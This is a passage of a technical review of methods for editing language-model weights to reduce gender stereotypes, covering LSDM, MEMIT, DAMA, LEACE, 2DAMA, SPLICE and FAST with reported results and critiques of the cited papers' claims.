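On the three main data sets, LSDM had the smallest gap in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and data set. The paper reports an average reduction of 71.4% for LSDM and 40.6% for fine-tuning, but the individual results average to about 59% and 44%, respectively. LSDM's advantage over fine-tuning is therefore about half as large as the paper's averages suggest.

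Cai and colleagues also reported P(he) + P(she). With LSDM, this sum stayed within about two percentage points of the original in every case except LLaMA 7B on Professions, where it fell from 32.2% to 23.4%. Part of the drop in the gap between the two probabilities in that case, from 24.0 to 5.7 points, therefore comes from the model being less likely to predict either pronoun. The gap fell by 76% in points, but by 67% as a share of the sum.

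The Professions test uses the same 299 occupations as the edit, so its average reduction of 67% shows that LSDM works on new sentences, but not that it works on new occupations. Cai and colleagues also tested ten new occupations that the original data set classes as neutral, and the gap fell by only 35%. The toy example predicts this weaker effect when the new keys overlap only partly with the edited ones. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the method remains weak for occupations unlike those in the edit.

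They also tried other layers in three of the models. In GPT-J, the WinoBias gap was 19.9 points before editing, 9.1 after editing layers 3–8, 12.9 after editing layers 13–18 and 28.1 after editing layers 21–26. In all three models, editing the high layers widened the gap on both Winogender and WinoBias. The tracing results would make a weak effect unsurprising, but they don't explain why the gap grew.

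### Does LSDM avoid catastrophic forgetting?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or abilities when a model learns something new. Cai and colleagues write that LSDM overcomes this problem, which they say affects all other debiasing methods. They used seven tests of common sense, reasoning and language understanding, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The table shows average accuracy across the seven tests.

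| Model | Original | Fine-tuning | CDA | LSDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 52.1 | 52.9 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 63.1 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| Baichuan-7B | 62.4 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 65.4 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 66.5 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 64.2 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 64.3 |

The results support the claim about LSDM, which never lowered a test score by more than half a point. The claim about other methods is too strong. Fine-tuning seriously damaged GPT-J, whose LAMBADA accuracy fell from 69.1% to 42.9%, but it lowered the two LLaMA models' scores by less than one point on average.

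The seven tests also measure only general ability, so they could miss damage to what the model knows about the edited occupations or about words whose meaning includes gender. An edit is most likely to damage knowledge close to it, because the keys for that knowledge are the most likely to overlap with the edited keys.

LSDM also made all its changes in a single batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, from a sample of 2,000 facts. As the edits accumulated, they increasingly affected other facts, and the model lost some of the earlier edits. With ROME, it lost almost three times as many. Repeatedly adding occupations to an LSDM edit might cause the same problem.

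### ROME and MEMIT in comparisons by other groups

Limisiewicz and colleagues got much weaker results from MEMIT on LLaMA 7B. The stereotype coefficient a_s fell by 11%, from 0.235 to 0.209. The factual coefficient a_f fell by 12%, from 0.320 to 0.282, so the edit didn't separate stereotypes from factual meaning. On StereoSet, SS rose from 71.9 to 72.0, and the WinoBias gap ΔS rose from 40.3 to 40.5 points. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed at 26.1.

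They attribute this to MEMIT changing only the values associated with the chosen keys, so an edit computed from one set of occupations doesn't generalise to others, such as the test occupations they had kept out of the edit. In the toy example, this is like editing "nurse" and testing "hairdresser", which doesn't move at all, or "librarian", which moves only part of the way. The edit included no words with factual gender, yet a_f still fell, which shows that real keys are less cleanly separated than those of "nurse" and "king" in the example.

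The choice of layers may also have contributed. The researchers applied MEMIT to nine layers selected by causal tracing, probably layers 21–29, where they used their own method. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) applied MEMIT to layers 5–10 of LLaMA, and LSDM failed in high layers. The random target and the high layers can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, lowered a_s to 0.144 with both unchanged, though it also raised perplexity to 51.1.

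Chen and colleagues ran ROME and MEMIT on BERT but did not describe the target they used. SS on the gender part of StereoSet was 60.28 before editing, 60.02 after ROME and 59.64 after MEMIT. ROME's improvement of 0.26 is smaller than its score's standard deviation of 0.28. On CrowS-Pairs, the score fell somewhat more, from 57.25 to 55.81 with ROME and 55.35 with MEMIT.

Part of the reason may be that SS doesn't measure how strong a preference is. In the toy example, the librarian's association with women shrinks from −1.0 to −0.4, but "she" remains the more likely pronoun, so a score like SS wouldn't change. Poor generalisation to new examples is a less convincing explanation here than for LLaMA 7B, because Chen and colleagues took the biases they wanted to correct from data sets including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs themselves.

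## How does DAMA project stereotypes out of several layers?

MEMIT's correction affects a new occupation only to the extent that the occupation's key overlaps with the keys of the edited occupations, which may explain why MEMIT barely changed LLaMA 7B. Limisiewicz and colleagues proposed DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), a projection edit that doesn't depend on the key. It finds the directions in an MLP layer's output that make one pronoun more likely than another, then changes the output matrix W so that the layer produces nothing along those directions, whatever the input.

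### The algorithm

DAMA edits several neighbouring layers, starting with the lowest. In each layer, Limisiewicz and colleagues take five steps:

1. They run the model on prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and save the key u at the last word. ROME takes its key from the subject instead.
2. For each prompt, they use gradient descent to find three value vectors, one that makes "he" likely as the next word, one for "she" and one for "they".
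3. They subtract the average of the three vectors from each of them, which leaves only the differences between the pronouns.
4. They compare these differences with the layer's actual outputs, W·u, and use partial least squares to find the directions that the two have in common. The first d directions become the columns of a matrix B.
5. They compute P = I − B·(Bᵀ·B)⁻¹·Bᵀ and replace W with P·W.

They then move to the next layer and repeat the process.

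In the second step, the value vector for pronoun o and prompt X is the vector z that minimises

−log P(o | X, z) + λ₁·KL[P(· | X′, z) ‖ P(· | X′)] + λ₂·‖z‖²

where "| X, z" means that z replaces the layer's output while the model reads X. The first term is small when the pronoun is likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and it penalises changes to the model's predictions on general prompts X′ without a stereotype. The third keeps z short. The researchers ran 20 steps of gradient descent with λ₁ = 0.0625 and λ₂ = 0.2.

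The fourth step uses partial least squares, which takes two sets of vectors and finds the directions in one that vary most closely with the other. The paper's description of this step must be incomplete, because it pairs all three centred values for a prompt with the same output W·u, and those three values add up to zero. The covariance between outputs and values would then be exactly zero, and partial least squares could not identify any directions. The working code presumably centres or pairs the vectors differently.

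The matrix P in the last step removes any component along the columns of B and leaves components at right angles to them unchanged. P·W has the same size as W, so the edited model has no extra parameters and runs at the same speed. Unlike LSDM, DAMA needs no target probabilities, because it only removes what distinguishes the pronouns, and the rest of the network determines how likely each one is.

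### The theorem behind the projection

Limisiewicz and colleagues justify the last step with a theorem. Let C be the subspace spanned by the columns of B, and let P_c = I − P be the projection onto it. They look for the matrix Ŵ that minimises

‖Ŵ·U − V‖²

on the condition that Ŵ·u is at right angles to C for every key u in U. The solution is

Ŵ = P·V·Uᵀ·(U·Uᵀ)⁻¹

The proof splits V into P·V and P_c·V. Since Ŵ·U contains nothing from C, Pythagoras' theorem gives

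‖Ŵ·U − V‖² = ‖Ŵ·U − P·V‖² + ‖P_c·V‖²

The last term doesn't depend on Ŵ, so dropping it leaves an ordinary least-squares problem with P·V as the target. The formula above is the standard solution.

The step from there to P·W assumes that the trained matrix is already the least-squares solution, W = V·Uᵀ·(U·Uᵀ)⁻¹. ROME relies on the same assumption. However, training reduces the prediction error of the whole network, which doesn't guarantee that each layer solves its own least-squares problem. In a follow-up paper, *Dual Debiasing* (2025), Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil call the assumption reasonable but don't test it.

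The projection doesn't need the assumption, because for any key q, P·W·q is the closest vector to the output W·q that contains nothing from C. But neither argument supports the original paper's further claim that the edit leaves the layer's other correlations unaffected. P multiplies the output for every key, including keys from recipes or computer code, and removes anything the layer represents along C.

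The theorem implies this because the inverse of U·Uᵀ exists only if the keys in U span the whole input space, and a condition on those keys is then a condition on every possible input. A MEMIT-style update could clear C for the occupation prompts alone and disturb other keys only where they overlap with those prompts' keys, but it would share MEMIT's weakness with new occupations.

### "Nurse" and "king" again

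The toy example from the discussion of ROME shows the difference. One row of W, (−1, 1, −0.5), produces the gender component of the value. Suppose a second row, (0, 2, 0), produces a component for royalty. If B contains only the gender direction, then B = (1, 0)ᵀ, and P sets the first row to zero and keeps the second.

| Word | Key | Gender before | After the ROME edit of nurse | After the projection |
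|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| librarian | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| hairdresser | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| king | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The projection fully neutralises the gender of "librarian" and "hairdresser", even if neither word appears in the data used for the edit. It does the same to "king", removing the male part of its meaning but keeping the royal part. Limisiewicz and colleagues left words with factual gender out of the data to protect them, but this can't work for a projection, which treats all keys alike. Only the choice of directions in B could protect these words.

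In a real model, less is lost, because gender information from the attention layers and the unedited MLP layers still reaches the end of the network.

### Settings and results

The researchers edited about a quarter to a third of the layers in each of the four LLaMA models from 2023. They removed a larger share of the output directions in the larger models.

| Model | Layers in total | Edited layers | Directions removed | Share removed |
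|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32 | 21–29 | 256 of 4,096 | 6% |
| 13B | 40 | 26–36 | 512 of 5,120 | 10% |
| 30B | 60 | 39–55 | 1,024 of 6,656 | 15% |
| 65B | 80 | 52–71 | 2,048 of 8,192 | 25% |

These are far more directions than you would expect from the toy example. The three centred values for a single prompt span at most two directions, so hundreds are available only because the values differ from prompt to prompt. Some of that variation may have little to do with gender.

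The next table shows the results before and after the edit. The regression coefficients come from occupations that the researchers left out of the edit.

| Measure | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_s (stereotype) | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.249 → 0.185 |
| a_f (factual gender) | 0.320 → 0.038 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 0.316 → 0.251 |
| b (lead of "he") | 0.072 → −0.006 | 0.070 → 0.059 | 0.092 → 0.059 | 0.095 → 0.100 |
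| WinoBias accuracy | 59.1 → 57.3 | 70.5 → 66.4 | 71.0 → 63.7 | 73.3 → 71.1 |
| ΔS | 40.3 → 31.5 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 35.7 → 27.2 |
| SS | 71.9 → 69.3 | 71.4 → 68.6 | 68.4 → 65.7 | 69.5 → 67.1 |
| LMS | 95.5 → 95.5 | 95.2 → 94.4 | 94.7 → 94.8 | 94.9 → 92.8 |
| Perplexity | 26.1 → 28.9 | 19.8 → 21.0 | 20.5 → 19.6 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

After the edit, an occupation's stereotype rating no longer has any measurable effect on the difference between P(he) and P(she) in LLaMA 7B. This result varied little across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The researchers didn't repeat the edit with different seeds for the larger models.

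The other models kept much more of the stereotype. In 2025 Limisiewicz and colleagues also ran DAMA on Llama 2 and Llama 3, for a total of seven models. The table below shows how much the edit reduced each measure.

| Model | Fall in a_s | Fall in a_f | Fall in ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 102% | 88% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 45% | 37% | 13% |
| LLaMA 30B | 60% | 50% | 26% |
| LLaMA 65B | 26% | 21% | 24% |
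| Llama 2 7B | 38% | 34% | 19% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59% | 50% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 73% | 45% |

DAMA worked better on LLaMA 7B than on the other models. Llama 2 7B is the same size, and the researchers again edited nine layers and removed 256 directions, but a_s fell only from 0.234 to 0.144. In Llama 3 8B, a_s fell more, but the intercept b rose from 0.082 to 0.144, so the general lead of "he" grew.

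In *DAMA*'s model card for the edited LLaMA models, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil describe the models as better suited to sensitive areas such as hiring, but recommend caution because bias is "not entirely erased". None of their tests involved hiring decisions.

### Why does a_s fall so much further than ΔS and SS?

Editing LLaMA 7B reduced a_s to zero, but it cut ΔS by only about a fifth and moved SS only about an eighth of the way to its target of 50. The edited model still prefers the stereotyped sentence in more than two-thirds of StereoSet pairs.

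This is partly because the regression tests almost exactly what the edit targets. DAMA finds directions that affect "he" and "she" at the end of a prompt like "The nurse laughed because", and the regression measures the probabilities of those two words after the same kind of prompt. WinoBias and StereoSet don't test for pronouns, and the directions that raise the probability of "she" may not be the ones that connect "girls" with "soft". The researchers also used a_s, b and perplexity to compare different numbers of layers and directions in LLaMA 7B, which would favour settings that do well on the regression.

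The location of the edit probably matters too, because DAMA does not edit MLP layers 0–5, where causal tracing found gender information at the occupation word. The vector for "nurse" may therefore keep its association with women, and later attention layers can still use it to determine whom "his" refers to.

Another difference is that ΔS and SS count which answer is more probable, while a_s responds to any change in probability. One WinoBias prompt concerns a mechanic who greets a receptionist "because he was in a good mood". Before the edit, LLaMA 7B gave the first token of "mechanic" a probability of 51% and that of "receptionist" 10%. The edit changed these to 20% and 19%, which almost removed the preference but left "mechanic" as the more probable answer. In the sentence about the nurse's shift, the edit made the result worse by raising the probability of the wrong answer, "patient",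 from 41% to 56%.

Finally, y = P(he) − P(she) shrinks when both pronouns become less likely. The table shows how much this happened in two examples from LLaMA 7B.

| Prompt | P(he) | P(she) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lifeguard laughed because | 26% → 9% | 11% → 10% | 37% → 19% |
| The nurse laughed because | 4% → 5% | 39% → 5% | 43% → 10% |

After "nurse", the combined probability of "he" and "she" fell by more than three-quarters. "They" didn't replace them, and the most likely next words became "the", "it" and "I". But this drop doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the edit also balanced the two pronouns for these prompts. "She" had been almost ten times as likely as "he" after "nurse", and the two are now equally likely.

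The fall in ΔS is less of an improvement than it seems, because most of it came from LLaMA 7B making new mistakes on pro-stereotypical sentences. The model's accuracy on these fell from about 79% to 73%, while its accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences rose from 39% to 42%. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that the stereotype had been helping the model with the sentences it newly got wrong.

In LLaMA 30B, the gap narrowed by 9.3 points, but accuracy fell on both halves, from 89% to 77% on pro-stereotypical sentences and from 53% to 50% on anti-stereotypical ones. The 13B model also lost accuracy on both, while the 65B model gained about two points on the anti-stereotypical half.

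### What happens to factual gender?

As the king example predicts, a_f fell from 0.320 to 0.038. In all seven models, the percentage fall in a_f was at least four-fifths of the percentage fall in a_s. DAMA therefore weakens the effect of a word's meaning almost as much as the effect of its stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues reported on a 2024 conference poster that the same layers store both kinds of gender information.

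The clearest individual example is the prompt "The boy stayed up because". The edit lowered the probability LLaMA 7B gave "he" from 54% to 9%, and "of" became the most likely next word.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the edit removed the information that boys are male from the model. The probability of "his" as the next word fell only from 8% to 7%. DAMA's value vectors were for "he", "she" and "they", so the edit may mostly have suppressed these words. Since a_f is based on the same difference in probabilities as a_s, it also falls when the model uses fewer pronouns.

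A measure based on the ratio of the two probabilities avoids this problem. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, used the same occupation ratings but replaced y with

log [P(he) / P(she)]

which stays the same if both probabilities fall by the same factor. They tested several projections, including SAL (spectral attribute removal), which removes the directions in a model's internal vectors that covary most with an unwanted attribute, here the stereotype rating. They applied it to the vectors from the last layer and left the weights unchanged.

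In the unedited Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in the factual rating multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. SAL reduced this factor to 5.9, and it reduced the factor for the stereotype rating from 3.6 to 0.8, where 1 means no effect. In Llama 3 8B, SAL reduced the factual factor from 19.0 to 3.5. A projection aimed at stereotypes can therefore weaken the model's use of factual gender, even by a measure that ignores the overall frequency of pronouns. This is only indirect evidence about DAMA, because SAL intervenes at a different point in the network.

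Veloso and Schütze (2026) offer an explanation in *GKnow* for why the two are hard to separate. They studied circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B, where a circuit is the smallest set of connections between a model's components that reproduces at least 80% of its behaviour on a task. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from a stereotyped word also fully reproduced the model's behaviour when a pronoun indicated the gender, as in "She identifies as".

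They then switched off the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotyped gender predictions. On their own prompts, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%. On prompts with factual gender, the probability of the correct answer also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%, and the model stopped preferring the correct answer in about a tenth of cases. On StereoSet, the probability of the stereotyped completion fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, which wasn't statistically significant. Testing only on StereoSet would have shown this small improvement but not the loss of accuracy on factual gender.

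Switching off a neuron changes an entry of the key, whereas DAMA removes output directions from the value. But if the model processes both kinds of gender with shared components, either intervention is likely to affect both.

### How many layers and directions?

To choose the settings for LLaMA 7B, Limisiewicz and colleagues kept the first edited layer fixed and added more layers above it. They also tried removing between 32 and 1,024 directions, doubling the number each time. Editing more layers or removing more directions lowered a_s and b but raised perplexity. They didn't include a_f in these comparisons, so they chose the settings without considering factual gender.

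The last two layers were an exception to this trade-off, because editing them as well made both the bias and the perplexity worse. This fits the tracing results, which suggested that the last few layers counteract the stereotype. In 2025 the researchers again found that the top two layers are best left unedited, this time using a later version of the method on Llama 2 13B.

With the researchers' chosen settings, DAMA raised LLaMA 7B's perplexity by 11% but changed its accuracy on four question-answering tests by at most one point. The only statistically significant change was a fall from 69.1% to 68.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by about two points on both parts of ARC. The researchers suggest this may be because they edited too many layers.

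LLaMA 65B lost much more. The table shows its accuracy on the three tests that the researchers ran on it, with the edited 7B model for comparison.

| Test | 65B before | 65B after | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 73.9 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.5 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 59.6 | 57.2 | 56.2 |

On both ARC tests, the edited 65B model does worse than an edited model about a ninth of its size. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the edit leaves performance "almost unaffected". Perplexity barely reflected this, rising only from 19.5 to 20.1.

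The share of removed directions is a plausible cause. If a layer's output were spread evenly over all directions, the projection would remove 6% of its squared length in the 7B model and 25% in the 65B model. The 65B model is also edited in 20 layers, compared with nine in the 7B model. The larger edit also reduced a_s less, by only 26%. The researchers say their search for the larger models' settings was coarse, so better settings might reduce both problems.

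## Can an edit remove stereotypes and keep true statements about gender?

DAMA doesn't separate stereotypes from true statements about gender well. An unbiased model should give "he" and "she" about the same probability after "The nurse laughed because". But it should still give "he" a higher probability after "The king laughed because", and it should still give "My mom gives birth to me" a higher probability than the same sentence about a dad.

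Some early methods for word embeddings exempted words with a gendered meaning, as Veloso and Schütze recount. This is harder with an MLP matrix, which processes every word. 2DAMA, the successor to DAMA, tries to solve this by looking for output directions that carry stereotypes but little factual information about gender. FAST instead adds a small network that learns which predictions to change.

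### LEACE: erasing a concept with the smallest possible change

2DAMA chooses its directions with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) instead of partial least squares. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) developed LEACE to change a model's internal vectors so that no linear classifier can detect a concept such as gender in them. They proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same average vector. A linear classifier with a convex loss can't do better on the individual vectors than on the class averages, so when the averages are equal, it can't do better than giving the same answer every time. Equal averages also mean that the vectors have zero covariance with the concept.

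Many transformations meet this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − Σ^½·Q·Σ^−½·(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The formula works in three steps:

1. Multiplying by Σ^−½ "whitens" the data, so that it varies equally in all directions.
2. The orthogonal projection Q picks out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the concept.
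3. Multiplying by Σ^½ undoes the whitening, and the result is subtracted from x.

If the concept is a single number, such as a stereotype rating, and s is its covariance with x, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − s × (sᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(x − μ)) / (sᵀ·Σ⁻¹·s)

The fraction has the same form as the one in ROME that determines how much of a correction another key receives.

For example, suppose the vectors have two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and only the first covaries with the stereotype, so s = (1, 0). An orthogonal projection like DAMA's turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). LEACE turns it into (0.5·x₂, x₂), replacing the first coordinate with its best linear guess from the second. The second coordinate contains no linear information about the stereotype, so neither does the guess. The average squared change is 0.75 for LEACE and 1 for the orthogonal projection.

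Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

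LEACE allows this because it equalises the averages for men and women overall, but not within each profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no method can do both if gender and profession are associated and the vectors are to keep any linear information about profession. Suppose that men and women do have the same average vector within each group, m₁ for professors and m₀ for everyone else. The overall averages for men and women then differ by

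β·(m₁ − m₀)

where β is the share of men who are professors minus the share of women who are. Unless β is zero, the overall averages can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, which means that the vectors no longer distinguish professors from other people.

He et al. worked with images rather than text. Their solution is to equalise the averages only within each group. For a language model, the most important group is words with a gender-neutral meaning, such as "nurse" and "mechanic".

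### 2DAMA: one signal to erase and one to keep

Limisiewicz and colleagues first built LEACE into DAMA. In this version, DAMA-LEACE, the new output matrix is

Ŵ = (I − Σ^½·Q·Σ^−½)·W

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's outputs. The concept is now a set of value vectors for "he", "she" and "they" rather than a single rating, so Q can cover hundreds of directions. The data determine how many, whereas DAMA's users have to choose the number themselves.

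2DAMA adds a factual signal to the stereotypical one. The stereotypical signal comes from 2,409 prompts, which combine 219 occupations with 11 templates. The factual signal comes from the same templates filled with words like "king" and "queen". A theorem in the paper gives two conditions under which LEACE can erase the stereotypical signal without changing the layer's covariance with the factual one. The two signals must be independent given the layer's output, and the output must covary with them along orthogonal directions.

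Limisiewicz and colleagues think the independence assumption is unlikely to hold in a real model. The theorem also needs a stronger condition than the one they give. Holstege and colleagues point out that LEACE leaves the second covariance unchanged only if the directions are at right angles after whitening. If the second coordinate in the example above covaries with factual gender, the two covariance vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, but LEACE changes the factual one to (0.5, 1). The proof assumes that whitening preserves right angles, as a rotation would, but whitening also stretches the space.

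A more basic problem is that no projection can separate the stereotyped gender in "nurse" from the factual gender in "king" if both use the same output direction, as in the toy example.

2DAMA therefore uses a compromise. It uses singular value decomposition to split the whitened covariance into perpendicular directions, then compares how strongly each direction covaries with the two signals. A threshold t determines which directions 2DAMA removes.

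Limisiewicz and colleagues state this rule backwards in the text of their January 2025 preprint. They write that they remove directions whose correlation with the factual signal is t times higher than with the stereotypical one, which would delete the information they want to protect. They repeat the sentence in the version published at the INLG conference later that year. However, a figure caption in both versions gives the opposite rule, that 2DAMA keeps a direction if its stereotypical covariance is below the threshold.

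With t = 0.05, 2DAMA kept 12–22 directions in each edited layer of Llama 2 13B and removed 304–782. The directions it kept held about 1% of the stereotypical covariance but 31–46% of the factual covariance. These results fit the caption, so in practice 2DAMA seems to keep a direction only if its factual covariance is at least 20 times its stereotypical covariance.

### How selective is 2DAMA?

A perfectly selective edit would reduce a_s, the effect of a word's stereotype, to zero and leave a_f, the effect of its meaning, unchanged. The table shows both coefficients after each edit, with the percentage of the original value in brackets.

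| Model | Edit | a_s (stereotype) | a_f (factual gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 |
| | DAMA | 0.144 (62%) | 0.205 (66%) |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 0.118 (50%) | 0.171 (55%) |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 (55%) | 0.187 (60%) |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| | DAMA | 0.099 (41%) | 0.160 (50%) |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 0.098 (40%) | 0.159 (49%) |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 (49%) | 0.206 (64%) |
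| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| | DAMA | 0.069 (26%) | 0.090 (27%) |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 0.084 (32%) | 0.157 (47%) |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 (53%) | 0.209 (63%) |

2DAMA is only slightly selective. It keeps a larger share of a_f than of a_s, by 5 percentage points in Llama 2 7B, 15 in Llama 2 13B and 9 in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B it keeps more than twice as much factual gender as DAMA does, but also twice as much of the stereotype, so it mostly acts as a weaker edit than DAMA.

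The second signal doesn't always help. In Llama 3 8B, DAMA-LEACE, which doesn't use it, is more selective than 2DAMA by 15 points. 2DAMA clearly improves on DAMA-LEACE only in Llama 2 13B.

In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the stereotypical covariance in every layer it edited, but a_s fell only to 49% of its original value, presumably because of the parts of the network it didn't edit.

2DAMA also lowered b, the general lead of "he", from 0.082 to 0.051 in Llama 3 8B, where DAMA had raised it. It cut the WinoBias gap ΔS in that model from 36.8 to 18.7 points, slightly more than DAMA did. However, accuracy on the two parts of ARC fell by 3.6 and 2.0 points, and the perplexity of Llama 2 7B rose from 21.3 to 23.7.

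Holstege and colleagues developed SPLICE, which requires the projection to keep the factual covariance exactly. In the two-coordinate example, SPLICE would give (0, x₂), which changes the vector more than LEACE does but leaves the factual covariance at (0, 1). They applied SPLICE to the last-layer vectors of the same three models. The table shows how strongly the factual rating affects the odds of "he" over "she", on the same scale as their results for SAL.

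| Model | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Both methods reduced the corresponding factor for stereotypes from almost 4 to between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means no effect. This is much more selective than 2DAMA, although the measures differ. SPLICE still changed the effect of factual gender, strengthening it in two models and weakening it in the third. It leaves the weights unchanged, and Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

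### Gender in translation

Factual gender matters more in languages that mark it on nouns and articles. A translator from English into German has to choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for "the doctor", and should match any pronoun that reveals the doctor's gender. WinoMT tests whether translations do this, using English sentences like those in WinoBias. ΔS and ΔG are the same gaps as before, but measured in F1 score for the gender of the translated occupation.

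Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R 13B, a translation model based on Llama 2 13B. For German, they used prompts in which the model has to begin a translation of "The salesperson is not working today" with "Der" or "Die". The Czech prompts were similar. They used no Russian prompts, so the Russian results show whether an edit carries over to another language. The table gives the results for 2DAMA with t = 0.05.

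| Language of the prompts | German ΔS | Czech ΔS | Russian ΔS | German ΔG | Czech ΔG | Russian ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 26.3 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 25.7 |
| English | 28.5 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 31.4 |
| German | 14.4 | 15.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 21.6 | 31.3 |
| Czech | 24.3 | 17.2 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 32.0 |
| All three | 24.0 | 18.7 | 1.3 | 8.1 | 23.2 | 33.4 |

Every edit reduced ΔS in every language, so some of the model's stereotypes seem to be shared between languages. German prompts worked better for Czech than Czech prompts did. But almost every edit also increased ΔG. After the edit with Czech prompts, the Czech gap between men and women was seven times as large as before. The researchers don't report the F1 scores behind these gaps, so part of the fall in ΔS may come from new mistakes on stereotypical sentences.

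The German figure of 14.4 is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives a ΔS of 22.6 for what appears to be the same edit, with the same ΔG of 3.3. The reduction is therefore either about a half or about a quarter.

Keeping more factual gender information reduced the imbalance in Czech. ΔG was 17.7 with DAMA-LEACE, 14.6 with 2DAMA and 7.2 when the researchers raised t to 1. In German, raising t changed ΔG from 3.3 to −10.1, so the model became much better with women than with men, a larger imbalance than the original 3.7.

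Translation into English hardly changed, but translation out of English got worse. The chrF score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 58.1 to 54.8 for German and from 53.8 to 49.9 for Czech. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that some of this drop may not reflect worse translation, because a test set that mentions more men than women gives a biased model higher scores.

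### FAST: a small network beside one layer

Chen and colleagues took a different approach with FAST (Fairness-Stamp). They add a two-layer network alongside one MLP layer:

FF′(x) = FF(x) + f(x·K′ᵀ)·V′

Training changes only the new matrices K′ and V′. Since the added term depends on the incoming vector x, it can correct the output for "nurse" and stay near zero for "king" even if both words use the same output direction, which no projection can do.

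FAST adds parameters and leaves the existing matrices unchanged, so strictly speaking it isn't a weight edit. In BERT, it adds about 1.6 million parameters, or 1.4% of the model.

The training objective combines three losses:

L = L_e + 40·L_s1 + 0.1·L_s2

- L_e is the absolute difference between the probabilities of a biased statement and its counterpart. For "Mom is more likely to take care of the child", the counterpart could be the same statement about a dad.
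- L_s1 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new predictions for the same prompts. It limits how much else changes.
- L_s2 is the same divergence for prompts like "Mom is", and it protects what the model associates with the group in general.

The first two losses conflict, because L_s1 penalises any change to the predictions that L_e is meant to change. None of the three losses includes true statements such as "My mom gives birth to me", so the model keeps these only if the added network happens not to affect them.

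### BiaScope: testing what the model keeps

To check this, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, BiaScope, with two scores. The retention score (RS) is the percentage of true statements about social groups for which the edited model makes the same prediction as the original. The paraphrase stereotype score (PS) is the percentage of reworded stereotypes for which the model still prefers the biased version, with a target of 50. PS is needed because an unedited model automatically has an RS of 100.

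RS measures agreement with the original model rather than truth. If the original model gets a statement wrong, an edit that corrects the mistake lowers the score.

The table shows the results for gender before and after FAST.

| Model | SS (StereoSet) | PS | RS after | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 → 51.16 | 59.17 → 50.80 | 95.83 | 84.17 → 86.30 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 → 54.91 | 60.26 → 53.83 | 82.14 | 91.01 → 89.42 |
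| GPT2-XL | 68.70 → 60.50 | 64.35 → 56.89 | 85.71 | 92.79 → 89.14 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 70.40 → 60.97 | 68.23 → 60.34 | 90.48 | 93.47 → 84.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 66.28 → 55.70 | 66.16 → 54.79 | 78.57 | 88.83 → 86.89 |

On BERT, FAST almost eliminates the preference for stereotyped sentences and keeps nearly all the tested facts. Most of the older debiasing methods that Chen and colleagues tested on BERT had a retention score (RS) between 58 and 75. ROME scored 97.22, but it barely changed the stereotype score (SS), so it had little opportunity to damage the facts.

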